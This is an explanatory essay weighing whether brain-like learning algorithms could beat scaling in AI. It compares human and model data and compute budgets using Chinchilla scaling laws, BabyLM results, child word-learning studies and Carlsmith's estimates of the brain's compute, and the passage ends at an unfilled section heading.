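# Can better architectures beat scaling? What the human brain's learning shows about AI

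## What is the argument from the brain, and what would it mean to beat scaling?

A large language model is a neural network, a system of many simple connected units, that learns by predicting the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. Developers have improved these models largely by scaling, which means making the network bigger and training it on more data with more computation, while keeping its design mostly the same. According to the argument from the brain, scaling is not the only way to improve AI and probably not the best. People learn to talk, drive and do science from far less material than a language model needs, so a far better way of learning must exist, and engineers could in principle build it.

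In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), a podcaster who writes about AI, estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language between birth and adulthood. A token is the unit of text a language model processes, on average somewhat shorter than a word. The leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is at least fifty thousand times as many. Patel puts the ratio close to a million. Researchers call this a difference in sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance.

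The gap in computation looks smaller and is much less certain. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025), an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, cites an estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A reader commenting on the piece put a human lifetime of brain activity at perhaps 3 × 10²³, nearly seventy times fewer.

### The four steps

The reasoning from these contrasts to a better AI design goes as follows:

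1. The brain reaches general competence with less data and less computation than current models need.
2. It does so because of its learning algorithm.
3. That algorithm, or another one as good, can run on computers.
4. Researchers can find it.

Raw counts do not prove the opening claim, because a child also sees, hears and handles things, and nobody can directly measure how many operations a brain performs. So the argument has to begin by establishing how much less data people need than AI models, and whether the brain uses less compute.

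Most of the disagreement is about the cause. Byrnes regards the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings. He argues that its design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and that people with this same design invented farming, computers and rockets, which evolution could not have prepared them for. He calls this an existence proof. One commenter on his essay objected that brains are such strange networks that researchers might not recognise a familiar algorithm even if the cortex were running one. The objection has some force, because the brain proves that its level of competence is possible but not that it uses a method machine learning lacks. Two rival explanations also need testing. Evolution may have done the training in advance, or larger networks or more computation per example may be able to close the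 data gap without a new algorithm. Either would weaken the inference from human learning to an undiscovered method.

As for computers, Byrnes points out that anyone with a correct and complete theory of the cortex could turn it into a simulation with the cortex's abilities. The harder matter is the price. Neurons and graphics chips are good at different things, and a learning rule that suits one may run badly on the other. Nobody can price an unknown algorithm, but the record of known ones gives some guide: how much of past progress came from architecture, and whether newer designs have beaten the transformer at equal cost. (The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the architecture on which most large language models run.)

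The main objection to the argument from the brain is that if a much more powerful kind of AI were possible, someone would surely have found it by now. Thousands of researchers have looked, the rewards are huge, and the literature contains no such thing. Byrnes, who rejects this reasoning, associates it with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that several alternatives to the transformer, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, match it without substantially exceeding it, which suggests that they all share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another reader answered that the bottleneck might lie in the overall approach these designs share. If so, their results are evidence against beating scaling by rearranging the parts of today's networks, but weaker evidence against doing so with a different kind of learner. This leaves open whether researchers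 would have found and published a better architecture by now, and how much the absence of a breakthrough proves.

Even if all four steps hold, scale could still matter, because whoever finds a better algorithm can scale that too.

### Architecture and learning algorithm

A neural network's architecture is what its units compute and how they connect. A learning algorithm is the whole procedure that turns data into a trained system. It includes the architecture, an objective (the quantity that training raises or lowers), and an update rule (how the network's adjustable numbers change after each batch of examples). The brain's advantage, if it has one, might lie in any of these.

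Researchers who doubt that scaling will suffice disagree about what needs to change. Some blame the structure of language models and others blame the way developers train them, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an overview by the news site Transformer. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, backs a design called JEPA (Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture). A language model predicts the next token, while JEPA compresses its input into a more abstract form and makes its predictions in that form, discarding detail that doesn't matter. A good part of this difference is in the training objective, despite the word "architecture" in the name.

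Patel also thinks evolution probably found the right loss functions and training settings, and left the learning itself to each lifetime. His podcast guest Adam Marblestone argued that the loss functions were the more important discovery. The essayist Gwern, in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, proposes a different way of training, using a hugely oversized network and a small, diverse and heavily filtered dataset, and updating the network's weights in very large steps. One of Byrnes's commenters, who had worked on models of the basal ganglia (structures beneath the cortex), suspected that the cortex does roughly the same type of thing as a transformer, and that language models have no equivalent of anything beneath it.

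These are proposals and hunches, not results, but they affect how to read the literature. If the brain's advantage comes from its learning objective, then years of research that changed the architecture but kept next-token prediction would not have tested that objective, and the modest gains from that research would be weak evidence against the brain's method.

### What scaling buys

To say whether a new design beats scaling, one needs to know what scaling delivers, and four quantities describe that.

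Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, and people often loosely compare them to synapses. Tokens are the units of data. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation; researchers measure training compute in FLOP and hardware speed in FLOP per second. Loss is a model's average prediction error, so lower is better. For a language model, it depends on the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that probability was one in eight, the loss on that token is the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.1.

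A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from the other quantities. The standard one comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), whose *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* introduced a model with the name Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text isn't fully predictable, and it should equal the entropy of natural text. A/N^a is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training it for a limited number of steps on limited data. The constants A and B set how large these two terms are, and the scaling exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Researchers estimate all five constants by training many models of different sizes and fitting the curve to their final losses.

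Because the exponents are small, progress by scaling takes a lot of compute. If we use 0.3 for both as a round number, halving the size penalty takes about ten times as many parameters, and halving the data penalty takes about ten times as many tokens. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so halving both penalties takes about a hundred times the compute. The two penalties are added together, so more parameters don't reduce the data penalty. Patel bases much of his case on this.

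For a fixed compute budget, there is a best split between model size and training data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it in three ways and found each time that parameters and tokens should grow in nearly equal proportion. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives this result from the scaling exponents for parameters and tokens, which are roughly equal and so keep the best ratio of tokens to parameters almost constant. The usual rule of thumb, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates, is about 20 tokens per parameter.

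Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their estimate by training Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on four times as much data, 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. They also changed the optimiser and a few smaller details, but the architecture stayed essentially the same. So a better model for the same compute is not, by itself, evidence of a better architecture. Anyone who claims to have beaten scaling has to beat a baseline that uses its compute well.

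The formula has limits as a forecasting tool. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to training runs that used little compute and used it to predict runs with more, in some cases fifty times as much or more. The predictions got worse as the difference in compute grew. Confident claims about where scaling will end up, whether optimistic or pessimistic, depend on this kind of extrapolation.

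### Three meanings of "beat scaling"

A new method could beat scaling by reaching the same result with less data, by reaching it with less compute, or by reaching a result that the old method could not reach at any scale. People conflate these claims, but evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

Data and compute, for instance, can trade off. A learner that replays each experience many times, or practises in its own simulation of the world, may need few real examples but a lot of compute, so it would look much more efficient measured in tokens than in FLOP.

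Claims that some results are unreachable are harder to express in terms of loss. If E is the entropy of text, no learner can average a loss below E on the same text, although the value researchers fit to transformers may be higher than the true entropy, in which case a better design could level off at a lower loss. The interesting evidence would have to come from performance on tasks. Byrnes's example is founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help. He expects language models will never manage this but some other kind of AI will.

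The compute-equivalent gain measures savings in compute by how many times as much compute the old method needs to match the new one. Suppose a standard transformer needs 6 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach a loss of 2.5, and a new design needs 2 × 10²¹. The compute-equivalent gain is three.

The measure shows how valuable small improvements in loss are. If both exponents are 0.3 and compute is split optimally between model size and data, doubling the compute removes only about a tenth of the loss above E. A design that removes that tenth without using more compute is therefore as valuable as doubling the compute.

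A gain that holds in a small experiment may not hold in a large one. If a new design shrinks A and B by the same fraction and leaves the exponents alone, its gain is the same at every scale. If it raises the exponents, the gain is scale-dependent and grows with compute. Moving both exponents from 0.3 to 0.36, for example, would multiply the gain by about 1.6 for every tenfold increase in compute, so a modest gain in the laboratory could become enormous at the frontier. A promising design can also lose its lead as it grows. Byrnes mentions a real example from a well-known 2020 scaling study, in which the loss curves for transformers do not coincide with those for LSTMs, the recurrent networks that led language modelling before transformers.

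### The main positions

Byrnes makes the boldest claim, that a brain-like method will need less compute than scaling and ultimately be able to do more. He guesses that a system could learn from scratch to human level on about one consumer gaming GPU. He says the guess rests largely on his opinions about what the brain computes, and he does not defend it in the essay.

Patel's claim is mainly about data. He believes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether", and that making current models larger can't make up the difference. But he also thinks AI companies can afford the waste, since they spread the cost of one training run over billions of uses.

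In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap* (2026), Samuel Knoche replies that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. He grants that some algorithmic ideas are missing but doubts they will look exotic. He expects human-like learning to take more compute of some form, while Byrnes expects it to take much less.

Others expect scaling to be enough. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told Patel in February 2026 that he still holds the view he wrote down in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". LeCun flatly disagrees, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose early work showed the power of scale, now says the field is back in an "age of research". Transformer surveyed the doubters and found little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

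## How much less data do people need?

A child hears between 10 million and 100 million words in early development, according to *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026). The range is wide partly because households differ so much. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) gives a rate of 100,000 to a million words a month, with a rough upper limit of 30 to 40 million by age three. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts the total at about 50 million by age five.

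Estimates for older children are mostly extrapolation. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) extends a 2017 study of children aged 2 to 48 months and estimates 100 million to a billion words by age 13. Knoche extends the same study to age 12 and gets tens of millions. The usual compromise is 100 million, which is also the limit in the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text.

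Patel assumes that a person hears and reads 2,000 words an hour, which adds up to his 200 million words by adulthood. Over 16 waking hours a day, that rate gives nearly a million words a month, the top of Frank's range for small children. If anything, Patel's count is therefore too high, which would make the gap between people and machines look smaller than it is.

Among open models, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, Qwen 3 on 36 trillion and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. Dividing those totals by the human counts gives the following:

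| Person's age | Words so far | Ratio to 15 trillion tokens | Ratio to 40 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, upper estimate | 40 million | 375,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 50 million | 300,000 | 800,000 |
| 12 or 13, usual estimate | 100 million | 150,000 | 400,000 |
| 13, highest estimate | 1 billion | 15,000 | 40,000 |
| Adult, Patel's estimate | 200 million | 75,000 | 200,000 |

Converting words to tokens would raise the human counts by about a third. That hardly matters here, because even with the highest count of a person's words, the model's training data is 15,000 times larger.

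But these ratios compare totals, and a model and a person don't end up knowing the same things. A large model's training text covers dozens of languages, case law and the source code of obscure software, and no adult knows all that. Children also learn from a lot besides words. A fair comparison has to count the rest of the child's input, or train a model on only as many words as a child gets and see how much it learns.

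### Counting the senses

A child who hears the word "cup" can usually see one, so children get visual data along with words. Yann LeCun argued in lecture slides from 2024 that vision alone gives a four-year-old more data than the largest language models get from text. He assumed that 2 million optic nerve fibres each carry 10 bytes a second over 16,000 waking hours, which gives 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes. A corpus of 10¹³ tokens at two bytes each is 2 × 10¹³ bytes, so the child receives 57 times as much data. Under the same assumptions, the ratio is about 170 by age 12.

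Knoche corrected LeCun's calculation in three places. LeCun had used 80 bits a second per fibre, but Koch and colleagues, working from recordings of guinea-pig retinas, estimated in 2006 that the human retina sends about 10. Knoche also counts the second eye as adding only a fifth more information, because the two eyes look at largely the same scene. These two changes reduce the flow to 1.2 × 10⁷ bits a second. Knoche also counts 2 × 10⁸ waking seconds, roughly the first twelve years of life, which gives a total of 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits.

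He also corrects the estimate for text. He takes a newer corpus of 40 trillion tokens and counts about 4 bits per token, assuming that a token has four characters and that each character carries one bit that a good predictor could not have guessed. The corpus then holds 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, and the child's visual input is 15 times larger.

The ratio of 15 could easily change under different assumptions. Knoche removes everything predictable from text before counting it, but he counts vision after only the retina's compression. His vision figure therefore still includes much that is predictable, since a child sees the same rooms and faces every day. If text is counted at its storage size of 16 bits per token, the ratio drops to about 4. With a 15-trillion-token corpus and 4 bits per token, it rises to 40.

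Patel's own estimate of sensory data is far smaller, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens between birth and adulthood. A 40-trillion-token corpus is still roughly a hundred to a few thousand times larger. He doesn't explain how he reached his estimate, but it implies roughly 25 to 1,000 tokens per waking second, while Knoche's retinal estimate, at 4 bits per token, implies 3 million. They disagree about whether people or models get more data because they disagree about how much visual input to count, and nobody has settled that. Byrnes adds that a comparison with sighted people should also include the images and video that today's models train on, which a text corpus leaves out.

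### What blind and deafblind people tell us

Patel answers the sensory argument by pointing to blind and deaf people, who never receive most of this data. He writes that they may lack skills tied to the missing sense but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. He adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. Byrnes makes a similar point about people born blind and about deafblind people.

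Neither cites research for this, and deafblindness is an imperfect test. Helen Keller, the most famous example, could see and hear until she was about 19 months old. Deafblind people still have touch and movement, and can receive language through their hands. Patel also gives no word count for deaf people, and a deaf child in a signing family may see a lot of language.

It is also unclear how much data blind children lose. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that vision makes up more than 99% of the brain's sensory input. If so, a blind child's other senses deliver at most about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits by age 12, a seventh of the data in Knoche's text corpus. But Knoche guesses that the other senses together supply roughly as much data as vision. In that case, a blind child still takes in about 15 times as much data as the corpus contains.

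The reply somewhat weakens LeCun's argument. If people born blind learn language and reasoning about as well as sighted people, then the enormous amount of data carried by the optic nerve can't be why a child needs only 100 million words. Some link between words and things may still be necessary, but touch, like sight, could provide it.

So far, giving small language models pictures has not made them noticeably better at language. The BabyLM Challenge has had a track that splits the 100 million words between plain text and text paired with images. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody beat the organisers' own image-and-text models in 2024, and that the only entry in 2025 did worse than those models. The organisers' models averaged about 55% on language tasks, much the same as a plain GPT-2 (an early OpenAI design) trained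 on text alone. This may be partly because the track supplied images in a preprocessed form, which limited what entrants could build.

### What a model learns from 100 million words

The main BabyLM tracks limit training data to 100 million or 10 million words but let entrants change almost everything else. The latest full results are from the third round, in November 2025. That round also capped passes over the data at ten, because more passes had improved scores the year before and favoured teams with more computing power. A model in the larger track could therefore process up to a billion words, counting repeats.

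Most of the evidence on grammar comes from BLiMP, a test of 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people agree with the answer key nearly 90% of the time, and the pooled judgement of several people agrees with it 96% of the time.

In Bazin and colleagues' review of these studies, GPT-BERT scored highest, with 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Charpentier and colleagues found that some models in the 100-million-word track did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Training on trillions more tokens therefore does little to improve a model's grasp of the common rules of English.

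The answer is different for grammar that a learner rarely sees demonstrated. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is", which belongs to the main clause: "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" A learner who had only learned to move the first "is" would produce "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children hear few sentences in everyday speech that distinguish the two rules. Linguists have long used such cases to argue that children must start with some knowledge of grammar.

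Small language models do badly on these cases. GPT-2 trained on 10 million words scored 65% on PoSH-Bench, a test built from them, and barely beat guessing on question formation. Increasing the data to 50 million words didn't help. Other models, trained on about 10 million words of transcribed conversation with children, failed to prefer the rule based on sentence structure and did hardly better than chance on other complex questions.

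Vocabulary, meaning and everyday knowledge lag as well. On EWoK, which tests whether a model can tell a plausible situation from an implausible one, scores in the third BabyLM round stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. In one of the papers that won an award from the organisers, models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children in their sensitivity to the unspoken rules of conversation, such as being relevant.

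Charpentier and colleagues also looked into testing the models by prompting alone, but had to give up the idea because models trained on so little data did not develop robust in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues had earlier found that the internal circuits for this ability form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training.

Wilcox and other BabyLM organisers (2025) concluded from the first round that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet by a humanlike process. Bazin and colleagues counter that no model consistently reaches human level on any of the grammar tests they reviewed, and that a model that passes over the text ten times is not a fair comparison with a child who hears each sentence once. The organisers had defended repetition in the early rounds by arguing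 that people can go back to their memories, but Bazin and colleagues find no justification for that assumption.

Scores from the fourth BabyLM round are still provisional. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese. In early May, the best English BLiMP score in that track was 80.75% (*Right Tool, Right Job*, 2026), lower than GPT-BERT had already achieved.

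### Which changes helped

GPT-BERT trains one network both to predict the next token and to fill in tokens hidden within a text. It scored 81% on the BLiMP grammar test after training on 10 million words, while GPT-2 scored 75% after 100 million. On this test, GPT-BERT's different objective and modified transformer more than made up for having a tenth of the data.

That comparison makes GPT-BERT look somewhat better than it is. It won the second round, which had no limit on repeated passes over the training text, and two thirds of its training text came from outside the BabyLM corpus, including some written by a much larger language model. In the third round, the organisers retrained it with ten passes over the BabyLM corpus, and it still did better than GPT-2, averaging up to 63.0% on the language tasks against GPT-2's 55.4%.

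GPT-BERT has been hard to improve on since. No entry in the 100-million-word track beat its best version. The winning entry for language tasks in that track scored 58.4% and generated text by diffusion, a method that fills in many hidden tokens over several rounds. In the 10-million-word track, one entry beat GPT-BERT's best version by 58.3% to 57.3%. It concentrated training on the hidden tokens that were hardest for the model to predict. Charpentier and colleagues found no strong link in either track between how much compute a team used and its score.

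Making the training more like childhood has helped less. Many teams tried ordering the text from simple to complex, but this brought no consistent gain. Child-directed speech also gave no advantage on BLiMP, where GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of transcribed talk with children scored the same as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia.

Feedback looks more promising, at least for storytelling. Mayer Martins and colleagues had a small model write stories and rewarded it based on a larger model's scores. After initial training on 90 million words, the small model improved as much from a million words of this practice as from 410 million more words of ordinary training. But the million words exclude the text of the roughly 331,000 stories the small model wrote, and the larger model was a Llama model trained on trillions of tokens. Its scores were also used to measure the improvement.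 Most scores on standard tests didn't change, although the small model got slightly better at tracking where things are in a story. A model that started with only 20 million words of training learned to write longer stories, but their scores stayed close to zero.

### Children speed up

Frank compared how fast learners improve during training, whereas all of these tests compare them at the end. His data came from 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. Parents had filled in a checklist at least three times for each child, marking the words the child could say.

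His model treats each word as a bucket that fills a little every time the child hears language. A child's ability at age t is

θ = ξ + κ log(t/a₀) + log H

where ξ is the child's basic efficiency, a₀ is a reference age and H is a constant for waking hours. The chance that the child says a given word depends on θ minus the word's difficulty. The important number is κ. If it equals 1, each month of experience counts for as much as the last, and the odds that a child knows a word double when the child's age doubles. If κ is above 1, later experience counts for more.

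Frank's estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across the five datasets. At κ = 11, a child's odds of saying any particular word almost triple between 20 and 22 months, a 10% increase in age. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and say it the next day.

He then trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard, and measured how quickly they learned to predict each word. The equivalent of κ in these models was around 1. To rule out an effect of repeated passes over the same text, he also trained separate models on increasingly large samples, starting at half a million words, and again found no acceleration. Each addition of data cut the remaining error by a constant proportion, as scaling laws predict, while children got increasing returns.

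It isn't clear how much of this comes from the way children learn. The formula's variable is age, and between one and three a child's memory, processing speed and control of speech all mature. These changes also affect what parents report their child saying. Frank's other possible explanation is "learning to learn", in which children use the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones. Language models can do something similar through in-context learning, but 24 million words is far too little for that to appear. So Frank's result applies to standard models trained on about as much language as a toddler hears, and doesn't rule out acceleration later in training.

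### Models trained on one child's world

Competitions like BabyLM train models on a mixture of subtitles, stories, encyclopaedia articles and conversation that no single child hears. To find out what a model could learn from real households, Feng and colleagues used transcripts of recordings from cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months in 20 English-speaking families. They trained a separate model on each family's speech, and others on the speech of several families combined.

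The models' grammar improved with more data even at this tiny scale. GPT-2 models that were each trained on one family's transcripts averaged 55% on Zorro, a grammar test with a child's vocabulary, and the model trained on all 2.8 million tokens reached 67%. Knowledge of meaning improved much less. The correlation between the models' and people's ratings of word similarity rose from 0.05 to 0.15, and scores on tests of world knowledge stayed at chance. Models trained on artificial dialogues written by GPT-4 improved faster on those tasks, so some of the weakness comes from the transcripts, which leave out everything the child could see.

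The recordings also cover only part of a childhood. The largest family transcript has about 725,000 tokens, less than a talkative household produces in a month.

In a follow-up from October 2026, *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank tested whether one child's language trains better models than another's. They took 100,000 words from each of 16 children and trained nine models per child, 144 in all. Every child's models predicted new speech from that child's home better than speech from the others, by 0.77 bits per word on average. About 95% of this advantage came from words missing from the training text, such as names and household terms. A simple program that counts sequences of up to five words reproduced much of the pattern of similarity between homes, with a correlation of 0.91.

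Mixing speech from up to 18 children, while keeping the total at 100,000 words, helped the models predict language from all the homes but did not clearly improve their grammar. With this amount of data, a transformer seems to learn mainly which words are used in a home and which words follow others. However, the training settings were not the best possible. Feng and Frank found that models usually did better with stronger safeguards against memorising and longer training.

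### The part of the gap that remains

The huge ratios in the table are a poor guide to how much data common grammar requires. A good small model gets close to adult accuracy on BLiMP with 100 million words, about as many as a 12-year-old has heard. But ten passes over that text amount to a billion words, and children already process grammar like adults by 50 million, so the model might need about 20 times as much exposure as a child, far less than 100,000 times.

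World knowledge is harder to judge. Small models have almost none, but they learn only from text, while a child can learn what happens to a dropped cup by dropping one. The gap in world knowledge could come from this difference in data as easily as from a difference in how well children and models learn.

Rare grammar is better evidence of a real difference in learning. Children master question formation by about five, while models given as many words or more still do little better than guessing. The senses can hardly explain this gap, because nothing in a scene shows which "is" to move, but innate knowledge might. Preschoolers can also learn a word from a few examples, whereas Olsson and colleagues reported that a standard transformer needs 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training before it begins to learn well from a few examples in its prompt. That is 50 to 100 times the 50 million words a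 five-year-old has heard. The ability is only starting to form at that point, so the ratio for equal skill could be much larger.

Even this part of the gap may not exist for neural networks in general. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, warn against treating the present limits of language models as permanent. They cite Ahuja and colleagues, who got a network to form questions by sentence structure by changing only the training objective. Earlier networks had learned the wrong rule from the same examples. The examples were not real speech to children, so nobody yet knows whether this change would work on what a child hears.

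## Does the brain really use less compute?

Neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so nobody can directly count the FLOP a brain performs. Researchers instead estimate how fast a computer would have to be to do everything a brain does. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, draws on consultations with more than 30 experts. It concludes that somewhere between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second is plausibly enough, and that 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough.

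Carlsmith estimates how much compute would be enough to match the brain, which may be more than the minimum needed. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks would be enough for a new one but not whether fewer would do. His estimate also assumes that someone has the right software.

### Counting spikes

A neuron signals to others by sending brief electrical pulses, or spikes, across junctions called synapses. Each spike that arrives pushes the receiving neuron's voltage up or down a little, depending on the strength of the synapse. Carlsmith's main method multiplies three numbers:

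FLOP per second = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in total. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but the average has to be far lower because spikes use a lot of energy. Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and estimated the average in the cortex at 0.16. Carlsmith uses an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, which means 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses every second.

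The last number depends on how much computation is needed when a spike arrives. In the simplest model, the computer adds the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage, which is one FLOP. Carlsmith's higher figure is 100 FLOP, to allow for complications such as a spike's effect rising and fading over several milliseconds. Using 1 FLOP at the low end and 100 at the high end gives his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

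This method counts no compute for a synapse when no spike is arriving. Some brain simulations instead update every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives. That takes 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, so even at one FLOP per update, these simulations need at least as much compute as the top of Carlsmith's range.

### How much of a neuron's biology matters

Simulating a neuron also requires calculating when it fires, and models of this differ enormously in how much compute they need. The "integrate-and-fire" model adds up a neuron's inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The Hodgkin-Huxley model tracks the flow of different ions through the cell's membrane. The model that needs the most compute, of those Carlsmith discusses, comes from Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained artificial networks to predict the behaviour of a detailed computer model of one large cortical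 neuron. They needed a seven-layer network to predict the timing of its firing to the millisecond.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP per second for one neuron | For 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 5,000 to 13,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley | about 10⁶ | about 10¹⁷ |
| Seven-layer network | 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10²¹ |

If the bottom row were right, a brain would get through GPT-4's entire training compute in under three hours.

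Carlsmith doesn't treat this result as strong evidence. A more thorough search might find a smaller network that does as well, and Beniaguev and colleagues were predicting a computer model of a neuron, not a living cell. When they removed one type of receptor from that model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough to predict it. Even if predicting a neuron takes a large network, that doesn't mean the neuron can do the network's work, just as a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work even though predicting it may take one.

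A biological detail counts as useful computation only if it changes the signals the cell sends and that change affects what the brain can do. Many details fail this test. For example, locusts have a neuron that helps them jump away from approaching objects, and researchers think the electrical activity in its branches amounts to a logarithm, an addition and a multiplication. A computer can do these operations without simulating any ions.

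Dendrites, the branches that receive most of a neuron's inputs, are the most likely place for useful computation that simple models miss. Inputs on the same branch can interact, so their joint effect can differ from their sum. Dario Amodei, who was advising Open Philanthropy at the time, argued that the branching shape limits how much compute this can add. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. Adding them up takes about 1,000 FLOP, and a final non-linear step, such as applying a threshold, takes perhaps 10 more, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs first go through 10 branches, each with its own non-linear step, the total rises only to 1,120. A neuron can't have more such branches than inputs, so under these assumptions branching can't raise the total more than about elevenfold.

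But this argument starts from a compute estimate that already includes an operation for every input at every time step, while Carlsmith's main estimate only includes operations for spikes. If dendritic branches need recalculating every millisecond, a few hundred of them could multiply the compute needed for each neuron by hundreds. Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much compute firing decisions take.

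Neuroscientists don't yet know how much detail is necessary. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations.

### Comparing the brain with artificial networks

Another approach is to take an artificial system that does roughly the same job as one part of the brain and scale up its compute to the whole brain, without considering cells. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina takes 10⁹ calculations a second, which he scaled up to 10¹⁴ for the brain. In 2019 Eric Drexler argued from deep networks that recognise images, transcribe speech and translate that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to match the brain.

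These estimates fall within the range obtained by counting spikes, which is somewhat reassuring. But they depend on knowing what a brain region does and whether the artificial system does the same thing. Some newer deep-network models of retinal cells take far more compute to run than Moravec's estimate. Carlsmith gives this approach less weight than the spike counts.

Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) makes a similar comparison for language. He assumes that the cortex runs at 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, that a tenth of it does the same kind of work as GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model), and that a thought lasts 0.3 seconds. A thought would then use 3 × 10¹² FLOP. He estimates that GPT-3 uses 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP to process a token and learn from it, ten times less. The usual rule of six operations per parameter gives about 10¹² for GPT-3's 175 billion parameters,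 which reduces the difference to a factor of three.

Equating a thought with a token is very loose, as Byrnes would probably agree. But if the comparison is even roughly right, the brain uses less compute in total because it learns from far fewer steps, not because each step takes unusually little compute. Much of the gap in compute would then come from the gap in data.

### A lifetime of computation

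Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second does the equivalent of about 10²⁴ FLOP by age 30, including during sleep. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that training took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025.

| Brain, FLOP per second | Total over 10⁹ seconds | GPT-4's training compute, relative to the brain's | Grok 4's training compute, relative to the brain's |
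|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 times as much | 50,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 times as much | 500 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | a fifth as much | 5 times as much |

In the middle row, the brain clearly uses less compute. At the high end, it still uses a fifth as much as Grok 4, but five times as much as GPT-4. Carlsmith also leaves a chance of up to 10% that the brain's abilities require more than 10²¹ FLOP per second. A lifetime would then take more than 10³⁰ FLOP, at least 2,000 times the compute used for Grok 4.

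The figures for AI models are less of a problem, although they are outside estimates because neither OpenAI nor xAI has published a total. The choice of model matters more. Companies have probably used more compute to train some newer models than xAI used for Grok 4, which would widen the gap. Other models took much less. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its main training run took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only three times the middle estimate for a brain.

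The brain and a text model also use their compute for different things. The brain's total includes seeing, moving and keeping a body alive, none of which a text model has to do, and it leaves out whatever computation evolution did beforehand. A trained model stores far more facts than any 30-year-old knows.

### Byrnes's gaming GPU

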